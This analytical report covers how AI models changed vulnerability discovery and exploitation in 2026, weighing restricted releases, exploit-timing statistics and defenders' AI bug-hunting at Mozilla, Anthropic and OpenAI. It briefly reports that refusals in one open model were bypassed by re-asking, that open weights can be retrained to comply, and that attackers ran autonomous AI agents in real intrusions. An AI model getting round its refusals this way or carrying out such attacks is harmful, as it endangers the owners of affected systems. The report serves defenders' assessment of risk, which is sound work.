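Attackers may not have to wait for open weights. If someone stole a restricted model's weights, the head start would end at once. Stealing an approved user's account would be easier, and nearly as useful until someone noticed, and the risk grows with each account a developer approves. Anthropic therefore requires Red Team members to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Approved users could also misuse their own access, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak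 Access* acknowledges that its checks will not prevent all misuse.

Governments can train models without publishing them, and AISI's comparison would miss those models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. The consultancy sells cyber defence, and its account does not establish which model the attackers used. Still, defenders mainly worried about a large state should probably not count on a head start of months.

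A developer can also catch up through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. The Decoder suggests this might explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at exploits, since the copied outputs may have come mostly from other subjects. If so, safeguards on a public model have a second benefit, because a competitor cannot copy answers that the model refuses to give. Any such benefit was brief in this case, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at exploits three months later.

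Safeguards on open models have achieved little so far. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's requests, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Even if a model refuses consistently, anyone who has its weights can retrain it to comply.

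Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, while a version trained on the full data solved 90.5%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement, perhaps because much of the skill needed to write exploits is ordinary programming skill. Other companies also need not filter their data, and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% when Moonshot ran it on the same test.

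Computing costs are not much of an obstacle either. A long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in AISI's December tests. Training is far more expensive, so American limits on chip exports to China might lengthen the lag. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If that is true, the limits can be evaded.

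### Whether the delay buys repairs

Restricting a model gives defenders time, which helps only to the extent that they use it to repair flaws. Suppose a new model makes it possible to find 12,000 flaws, and defenders could repair 500 a month if they all had the model. If the developer releases it to everyone without safeguards, attackers have it from the first day, and the dangerous period lasts for the 24 months that defenders need to repair the flaws.

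Now suppose the developer gives the model only to selected defenders, who repair 200 flaws a month, and attackers catch up after five months. By then the defenders have repaired 1,000 flaws. Everyone has the model from that point, so repairing the other 11,000 takes 22 months. The restriction shortens the dangerous period by two months, but the whole job finishes three months later, in month 27. If the selected defenders had repaired 500 flaws a month, the dangerous period would have been five months shorter.

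In this simple case, a restriction always helps if defenders repair anything during it, but the speed of repair matters more. If defenders could repair 1,000 flaws a month once everyone had the model, the dangerous period would fall from 22 months to 11. No plausible extension of a five-month head start, at 200 repairs a month, would shorten it as much. Anthropic seems to agree that repair is the priority, since in June it named verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

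Defenders have repaired flaws, but the evidence does not show that the restriction caused the repairs. CyberScoop reported in June that defenders had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product. At the time, the product ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy. Glasswing's members have also repaired flaws, but some of them might have done the same work with public models.

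The head start also has to cover the time it takes to install fixes. In the invented example of the document server, the hospital installed the fix 104 days after the researcher found the flaw. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared 136 days after Mythos 5. At the hospital's pace, defenders would have had to find a flaw within the first 32 days, by 11 July, to have the fix installed before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. For many users, the suspension took up more than half of those days. Partners who had worked with Mythos Preview since April had longer.

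Even that calculation overstates the head start, because attackers can use a weaker model to learn from a released fix. Epoch AI ran a controlled test of this with GLM-5.3, the model that Barry placed 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones. GLM-5.3 studied Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users and built working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A restricted model can therefore give defenders months to find a flaw and prepare the fix in private, but once the fix is public, they have to install it before attackers use the models they already have to turn it into an exploit.

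## How quickly and how often attackers use flaws

Records of real attacks show what attackers have done so far, whereas laboratory tests show what AI could help them do. People often confuse two measures drawn from records of attacks. Time-to-exploit is the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack, and it covers only the flaws that attackers use. The exploited share is the proportion of all disclosed flaws that attackers use. If attackers used only ten of a year's flaws, each on the day it was disclosed, time-to-exploit would be zero days, but more than 99.9% of the flaws would go unused.

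Among the 2025 intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify, 32% began with an exploit. That was more than any other method, but most attackers got in by other means, such as deceiving staff over the phone.

### How soon attacks begin

The best-known series, from Google and its security firm Mandiant, measures the average time from the release of a fix to the first attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives averages of 63 days for 2018, −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025, where a negative number means that attacks began before the fix was released. Help Net Security also reported averages of 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023.

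Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a fix is out. They often do, but the average can fall without any attacker getting faster. Suppose attackers first use seven out of ten flaws 20 days before the fix, and the other three 40 days after it. The mean is (7 × (−20) + 3 × 40) / 10 = −2 days, though none of the ten was first used 2 days before its fix. If eight of the ten are zero-days the next year, with the same timings, the mean drops to −8 days, though attackers are no faster.

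The mix of flaws affects Mandiant's data too, since 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in its 2023 study were zero-days. The study also covered only flaws disclosed that year and was too early to count any that attackers first used in 2025, so it largely missed long delays. AI probably had little to do with the decline, since most of it had happened by 2023, when models were much weaker. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

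The security firm VulnCheck gets very different numbers. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, measures the time from the appearance of the CVE entry to the earliest evidence of an attack. The median was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck includes every flaw first known to be attacked in the period, however old the flaw is. The table uses the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

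| First known attack, relative to CVE publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

These counts explain much of the disagreement with Mandiant. Of the 336 flaws that attackers used in 2025 either before publication or within a month of it, 76% had been attacked by publication day, close to the 70% share of zero-days in Mandiant's study. VulnCheck's median is much longer mainly because it also includes hundreds of older flaws.

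The counts also suggest a change in 2026. Over half a year, attackers used 75 flaws in the month after publication, up from about 40 per half-year in 2025. The number they used by publication day fell slightly, from 128 per half-year to 116. One would expect this pattern if defenders with AI are disclosing flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first. But half a year is a short period, and a change in who reports attacks to VulnCheck could produce the same pattern. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that the share of flaws attacked by publication day rose in 2025, from 23.6% in 2024.

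The fall in the median from 120 to 80 days is weaker evidence that attackers are speeding up. When many more flaws become public, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is new, so the ones they use will be younger on average even if they work at the same pace.

### Why the steepest trend is unreliable

A much more dramatic series comes from Zero Day Clock, a website that many well-known security experts have endorsed. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports the site's median time from a flaw's publication to an exploit as 771 days in 2018, 68 in 2021, 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. The site's operators set negative values to zero before taking the median, so a median of zero means that at least half the flaws had an exploit by the time of publication. According to the site's description of its method, the exploit can be a demonstration posted on GitHub, which attackers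 may never have used.

Jericho (2026) argues in *Zero Day Clock* that the trend mostly reflects skewed data. Jericho works on VulnDB, a competing commercial vulnerability database, but raises specific objections. The site defined the interval as ending with a confirmed attack in one place and with the availability of an exploit in another. CVE entries often appear after the real disclosure, which can make an ordinary flaw look like a zero-day. The site counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB had 89.

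The early years are probably the weakest part of the series, because few organisations kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. The American cybersecurity agency CISA first published its list on 3 November 2021, with 287 entries. If attackers used a flaw on the day it became public, 1 June 2018, but the only record of the attack is that first CISA list, the flaw gets a time-to-exploit of 1,251 days. An exploited flaw disclosed today is likely to be listed much sooner, so the measured time falls even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

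*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) shows how common this problem is. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, collected 3,756 dated records of exploitation from public sources. In 64% of them, the date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and 1,041 dates fell on days when somebody had added a large batch of entries. Only 875 dates came from first-hand observation, nearly all by decoy computers. In their first measurement, 40% of the dates had turned out to mark the publication of an exploit rather than an attack.

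The security firm Rapid7 measures the time until a flaw enters CISA's list. According to its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 in 2025, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. Faster attackers would shorten these times, but so would faster work at CISA.

All of these series suggest that times are getting shorter, but none gives a reliable rate of decline. VulnCheck's counts are more useful than the averages for deciding how quickly to install fixes. In the first half of 2026, 61% of the exploited flaws had been public for more than a month before the first known attack. An organisation that installed every fix within a month would have been ahead of those attacks, if a fix was available. No installation schedule would have been fast enough for the 23% attacked on or before the day they were published.

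### What share of flaws attackers use

VulnCheck calculates the exploited share by dividing the number of flaws whose first known attack came in a given period by the number of CVEs published in that period. The share peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. It was 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). It was still near 1.4% in mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

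This ratio is not the chance that attackers will ever use a given flaw, because its two numbers cover different flaws. Three in ten of the flaws in the first half-year's count had been public for more than a year. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* followed CVEs published since 2017 and found evidence of attacks on 3.7% of them. Estimates also depend on how many attacks analysts can see. VulnCheck's own decoys recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 flaws, and 12 of those were on CISA's list.

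If attackers keep exploiting 1.4% of disclosed flaws, the number exploited will rise quickly along with disclosures. About 100,000 disclosures by mid-November would mean roughly 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with 884 in all of 2025. VulnCheck had counted 495 by the end of June, an average of 83 a month. Reaching 1,400 would take about 900 more in the next four and a half months, or around 200 a month.

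Such a jump is possible, but there is little evidence for it, and it should have shown up clearly in other counts by now. The November figure may repeat the one from June. If attacks had instead continued at the pace of the first half-year, the total would be about 860 and the share would have dropped below 0.9%. Only a full count for the second half of 2026 can show which reading is right.

The figures for the first half-year are firmer. The number of exploited flaws rose by 10% over the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs rose by 45%. There are several plausible reasons why attacks did not keep up:

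- Attacks lag behind disclosures. Since most exploited flaws had been public for over a month, many flaws disclosed in spring may not show up in the attack data until later.
- Attackers don't need many flaws. A criminal group with one reliable exploit for a widely used product gains little from ten more, and it still has to find victims, move through their networks and collect the money.
- Many flaws are not worth the trouble. In Mandiant's 2023 data, 72% of the flaws with a public exploit had no known attacks. Attackers quickly used a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin but took much longer over a complicated one in Fortinet's network equipment.
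- Some attacks go unseen, especially those on a few chosen targets.

AI could weaken the third reason in particular. If a model can write a difficult exploit for a few hundred dollars, fewer flaws will be too complex for attackers to use. Attackers may also be less short of time as agents take over more of each intrusion. The low share in early 2026 is therefore only modest evidence of what will happen in 2027, when more attackers will have strong models.

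### Flaws that AI found first

In July 2026 VulnCheck published a separate count of flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3% (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Garrity concludes that attackers are no more likely to use flaws found with AI than other flaws, and that for now strong models help defenders more than attackers.

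Comparing the 1.3% with the overall 1.4% is misleading because the 1.3% counts attacks on a fixed group of flaws, while the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws from earlier years. A fairer comparison would use only the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's counts imply that attackers had used between 0.5% and 1% of these by the end of June. AI-found flaws may attract more attacks than others, perhaps because researchers point their tools at important software. But some AI-found flaws had been public for longer, and with only 14 cases, their true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.2%.

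A more basic limitation is that the 1,061 flaws include only those that researchers found and disclosed, not any that attackers found with AI and kept secret. The low rate suggests that publishing many AI-found flaws has not led to a matching rise in attacks, but it provides almost no evidence about what attackers find for themselves.

### Google's count for 2026

Google published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) on 30 September. According to Greig, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average of exploited flaws therefore rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives an increase of almost 100%, which may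 be measured against the same months of 2025.

Google's total is much smaller than VulnCheck's because the two companies track different attacks. By Google's count, attackers used about one in 500 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The growth in Google's count is more informative than its size. It grew faster than VulnCheck's, which rose 10%, although the two comparisons cover different months.

Google attributes the increase to attackers' rapid use of known, high-risk flaws rather than to a flood of new zero-days. This fits the rise in VulnCheck's table for the month after publication. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI study fixes and public notices than to search for unknown flaws. That could explain the faster attacks on known flaws, but so could a better-organised criminal market.

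Attackers can use flaws that defenders discover, as happened with BeyondTrust's remote-access software. An AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in the software on its own, and the flaw became public in February 2026. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days, and five more within seven. Google's account does not establish that any of the six groups used AI to exploit the flaw.

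### Attacks attributed to AI

Investigators often struggle to tell whether attackers used AI. The evidence is strongest when the company running the model can see what the attackers asked it to do, as Anthropic could in the 2025 espionage campaign. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company can see those requests, so investigators have to rely on the code and on how the attack unfolded.

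In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. The code showed signs of AI, including an invented severity score and textbook-like formatting (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the exploit.

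The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but their mistakes probably interfered. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company's discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack. The case is fairly firm evidence that AI helped develop the exploit, but not that the exploit caused large-scale harm.

A later campaign in 2026 did reach many victims, through recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) write in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* that the attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and run exploits. The campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. The agents broke into the first real system in under four hours, but this is not a time-to-exploit in the usual sense, because the flaws were already public when the attack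 began.

The PaperCut figures need some caution because Cosandal and colleagues, who built a mathematical model of attack and defence, mention the campaign only as a reported example and don't examine how investigators established the agents' role. If the report is right, the number of agents matters as much as their speed, because hundreds of agents can adapt an exploit to many different systems at once, whereas one person can try it on only a few. The attacker needed no zero-day, and organisations that had already installed the fixes should have been safe from these exploits.

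Assessments of how attackers use AI changed during 2026. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, judged that AI-enabled attacks became more visible in the first half of the year but mostly added to established methods. AI usually handled single steps, such as writing malware, rather than whole operations. By 16 November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks. The post also promoted Google's own AI defence product, but the PaperCut campaign also suggests such a shift. The evidence supports the view that autonomous attacks now happen, but it is too patchy to show what proportion of all attacks they make up.

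### When a rumour is enough

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who works on open-source software, reported that his AI agents had found an exploit for an undisclosed flaw well before the public fix, working from only a rough idea of what the flaw was about. This challenges defenders' usual assumption that attackers can't learn much about a flaw until somebody publishes the fix or a description. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the mere rumour of a security problem seems to give attackers enough to go on. The programmer Simon Willison added that open-source projects would need new ways of handling embargoes.

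This is one expert's experience, not a controlled test. Madhavapeddy knows open-source software well, and an attacker with less knowledge might have chosen the wrong part of the program or failed to recognise a real flaw. The result is still plausible, because a hint about the affected component greatly narrows the search and an agent can check many possibilities with little effort. Open-source projects are especially exposed because their code is public and volunteers often discuss problems in channels that outsiders can read.

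A rumour can also distort the statistics. If attackers hear of a flaw during the embargo and use it before the fix is out, analysts will record a zero-day and a negative time-to-exploit. It will look as if the attackers found the flaw on their own, even though they heard of it after defenders had found it.

In the example of the invented document server, a leak could leave both the bank and the hospital exposed for longer. If a rumour of the flaw spread on 20 March, 25 days before the fix came out, and criminals had an exploit a day later, the bank would be exposed for 26 days instead of none, and the hospital for 85 days instead of 56. In that case, a faster fix would help the hospital, because an update released on 14 March would come out six days before the rumour began.

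## What defenders have found with AI

Records of attacks cover only the flaws that attackers have used, a small share of the flaws in software. Defenders' searches reveal more about the rest. In late 2024, an AI made news by finding one unknown flaw in a widely used program. By April 2026, one browser maker was fixing hundreds of AI-found bugs in a month.

### The early searches

In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite, a small database program that runs inside most phones and browsers. Google's researchers had confirmed the error and reported it in early October. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the error reached any official release.

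DARPA, the American defence research agency, tried the idea on a much larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in open-source projects totalling 54 million lines of code, and seven teams' systems had to find and repair them without human help. Together the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. Because the organisers had planted the flaws, they knew that all seven systems had missed the other 23%. Nobody can calculate that share when searching real software, because the total number of flaws is unknown.

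The security start-up AISLE used its AI system to search for flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on. AISLE found all twelve of the flaws that OpenSSL announced in January 2026. OpenSSL's developers confirmed them by issuing fixes and CVE numbers. Three of the flaws were more than 25 years old, although experts and automated tools had examined the code for most of that time.

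In February 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on open-source libraries shortly before releasing it. The model found more than 500 high-severity flaws with hardly any instructions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic's staff or outside researchers checked each one.

Anthropic also tried Opus 4.6 on Mozilla's Firefox browser. In two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. According to Anthropic, those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. Mozilla's engineers confirmed the first report and then asked for more. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes several engineering teams working through more than 100 bug reports, much as they would respond to a security incident. Most of those bugs were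 therefore not vulnerabilities, but the teams still had to review them.

### How an AI search works

Until shortly before this, AI-written bug reports had mostly been a nuisance to open-source projects. Anyone could generate a plausible report in seconds, and a maintainer might need hours to find out it was wrong. Mozilla had tried having older models, such as GPT-4, read risky code and name possible flaws, but the models raised too many false alarms to be useful.

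What changed, besides the models, was that the newer systems could run the program and test their own guesses. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how its system does this. Applied to the invented document server, with its unchecked file names, the search would go roughly like this:

1. The system picks a target. Mozilla combines human judgement with automated signals to choose particular files and functions, and many copies of the system search different files at once. In the document server, a routine that handles names typed by outsiders would be an obvious choice.
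2. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong. Here it might notice that the routine reserves room for 256 characters and never checks the length.
3. The model writes a test that should trigger the problem, and runs it on a copy of the program in a closed environment. If nothing happens, it changes the hypothesis or tries something else.
4. The system confirms the result. The test copy contains a checker that stops the program and reports an error when it writes outside its reserved memory. If the checker reports one, the flaw is almost certainly real.

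Techzine reports that a second model then reviews the first one's work, and the system compares the result with bugs Mozilla already knows about. An engineer sees it only after both checks.

In its basic instruction, Mozilla tells the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test for it. Since there may be no bug, this instruction alone would encourage the model to make one up. Requiring a test makes the instruction safe to use, because a test for an invented bug won't crash anything.

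Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, thinks an easy test of success also explains why AI became good at this work so early. In *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026), he argues that developers can train a model on thousands of attempts if a computer can score each one. But he points out that while a crash proves there is a flaw, a failed attempt doesn't prove the code is safe. A scan that finds nothing may just mean the model wasn't good enough.

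Automatic confirmation also works better for some flaws than for others. Memory errors are the easiest to confirm, because the checker doesn't need any information about what the program is for. If the document server let staff read another department's files, nothing would crash, and the checker could detect the flaw only if it had been given the rule against it. About seven in ten of the CVE entries Anthropic has made public from its open-source searches concern memory errors. AI has also found other kinds of flaws in these searches, including one that let outsiders log in to a chat program as administrators.

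A confirmed flaw may still be of little use to an attacker. Firefox runs the code from web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity based on the type of crash it causes and doesn't normally try to build an exploit. It sensibly prefers fixing bugs to arguing over which ones are exploitable, but its count of high-severity bugs therefore doesn't show how many attacks are possible.

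### The large programmes of 2026

Mozilla had its system running with Opus 4.6 before it got access to Mythos Preview, so it could swap in the stronger model. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, and its breakdown implies that AI had found about four in five of them. Of the others, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the rest with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or distorted inputs to see what makes it crash.

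Some of the bugs that AI found had survived many years of fuzzing. One appeared only when a web page contained a table with more than 65,535 rows and an unusual setting, a combination that random inputs would rarely produce. Two others were 15 and 20 years old. Mozilla wrote that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. But no human team could have found so many so quickly.

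Mozilla was one of many organisations using the model. In May Anthropic reported that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. These are the partners' own counts, and outsiders can't check most of them because the details stay secret until users have installed the fixes.

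By May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% of the assessed flaws as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, up from 1,596 flaws in 281 projects on 22 May (Openwall, 2026).

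The firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic sends them the most serious ones first, so the 94.2% rate may not hold for the rest. The flaws counted as valid also include ones that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

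Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings in Anthropic's ledger at the end of August. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also recalls that Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a program that transfers data for a vast number of other products. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability.

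This is a much worse rate than 94.2%, but five reports from one project are too few to outweigh more than 6,000 reviews. The severity gap is more serious because, if maintainers elsewhere would also downgrade close to half of the flaws Claude rates high or critical, the headline counts of severe flaws are far too high, though even half as many would be a lot.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has covered more code, but OpenAI has published less detail about it. *Daybreak* (2026) reports that OpenAI's scanning product, Codex Security, examined more than 30,000 codebases between March and June. For open-source projects, OpenAI worked with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers checked every flaw by hand before reporting it to a maintainer. The engineers considered this check essential because the models still produced many false positives. Mozilla's experience was better, perhaps because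 it had built its tests around one program that its own engineers knew well.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) gives results for individual systems as of June:

- In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, OpenAI's model found hundreds of issues. It proved 32 of them with working demonstrations, and 24 of these gave an ordinary user greater powers over the machine.
- Researchers confirmed 34 flaws in FreeBSD and a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, two other operating systems.
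- They found more than ten exploitable flaws in Safari in about a week, and five in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported in August that a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had found two more flaws in V8, at least five in a mobile operating system, three critical ones in a database and more than 400 in an operating system kernel that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's researchers validated the V8 flaws before reporting them, and Google issued a fix.

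Governments have also started to search their own systems. In Britain, Project Dromos found 1,352 weaknesses across 18 government departments. If that figure includes wrong settings and missing updates, as such surveys often do, it isn't comparable to counts of new flaws in Firefox or Linux. Those weaknesses may matter just as much to the departments, though, since attackers can use either kind.

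### The effect on disclosure totals

The CVE count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the 2025 total. Trivial flaws could account for much of the rise, so Epoch AI looked only at high- and critical-severity flaws reported by 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. These organisations reported more than 3.5 times as many in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Chrome fixed a record 429 flaws that June.

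The timing suggests that AI caused much of the rise, but the programmes with public results account for little of it directly. By early November, Anthropic's search of open-source software had led to 230 CVE numbers, about 0.2% of the year's total. VulnCheck's July count of 1,061 flaws credited to AI equals about 3% of the CVEs published in the first half of the year. Most of the increase must therefore come from other sources. Companies scan their own code without mentioning AI in their notices, and independent researchers use models anyone can buy. Epoch AI adds that more people may have become interested in looking for bugs.

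Changes in counting also affect the totals. Firefox 150 fixed 316 bugs that Mozilla had found internally, but Mozilla published them under just three CVE numbers. If each bug had received its own number, the same release could have added 316 entries to the catalogue, with no difference in the software. Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw it finds internally, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer say the CVE rules themselves may change, which could push the totals up again. They also warn that companies needn't number the flaws they find themselves, so a company with few CVEs may just be leaving those flaws unnumbered.

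### Whether the latent pool is running out

Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said in April that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Two weeks later, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they hadn't yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs but were pleased with their progress. If they were getting close to that, later scans should find fewer bugs, even with better models. Firefox is a good place to test this, because several models have searched it in turn.

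Mozilla fixed 258 security bugs in 2025, an average of 21.5 a month, according to monthly figures that Willison transcribed from its chart. In the first four months of 2026 it fixed 25, 61, 76 and 423. The figures after April cover only particular releases and models. For September, Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) reports that Mozilla counted 76 vulnerabilities in Firefox and called almost half of them critical. For October, TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports that Firefox 159 fixed 167 security flaws found with OpenAI's AI. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim about a newer model.

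| 2026 | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| February | Flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6 in two weeks | 22 (14 high severity) |
| April | Bugs found by Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 (180 high) |
| September | Vulnerabilities in Mozilla's list at the end of the month | 76 |
| October | Security fixes in Firefox 159, from all sources | 167 |
| November | Flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber | 81 (all high) |

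Mythos Preview found twelve times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had found two months earlier. The increase came partly from the better model and partly from a search system that Mozilla had built in the meantime and ran on many machines at once. Still, it shows that Opus 4.6's February scan was far from thorough.

In November, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla had been scanning with leading models for most of the year. That is 45% of the 180 that Mythos Preview had found in April. The drop could mean that Firefox is running short of flaws that AI can find, particularly since the later model should be stronger. But finding 81 serious flaws would be surprising if few were left. Before 2026, Mozilla and everyone who reported to it took almost four months to find that many bugs of any severity.

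The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI and Mozilla may have searched different parts of the browser and used different amounts of computing power. 何 writes that the 81 flaws had accumulated since April, so they may not come from a single scan. Some may also be in code written after April, in which case Mythos Preview did not miss them.

The number of fixes per release hasn't fallen steadily. Firefox 159 had a little over half as many fixes as the 316 internal ones in Firefox 150. But Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, so each covers less time, and the weekly rate of fixes has probably fallen by less than half. The safest conclusion is that fixes have dropped since the surge in April but remain far above their 2025 level.

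A cleaner test would rerun the old model on the repaired code until it found almost nothing, which would show whether defenders can exhaust what one model can find. It would then run the new model on the same version with the same budget, to show how much a better model adds. The published Firefox figures don't separate what the old model could still have found from what only the new model could find.

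Other programs also gain new flaws as their code changes. Of the five V8 flaws that OpenAI reported in June, three had entered the code only days before the researchers found them and Google fixed them. Searching every change as programmers make it, as Mozilla plans to do, could stop new flaws from replacing the fixed ones. This is also more manageable than searching decades of old code, because the amount of new code each day is limited.

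Anthropic's open-source search shows no sign of slowing. Its list of candidate flaws grew by about 3,100 between late May and late August, and by another 11,800 in the ten weeks to 2 November. The share that reviewers confirmed rose slightly over the same period, though it might be expected to fall if few flaws were left to find. But Anthropic was covering more projects, and probably using newer models, so this growth indicates how much unsearched software remains, not whether any one project is nearly free of flaws. OpenAI's latest Linux figures are even harder to use. GPT-6 Cyber "reproduced" 1,724 kernel flaws and built 948 working exploits, but people may already have known about those flaws.

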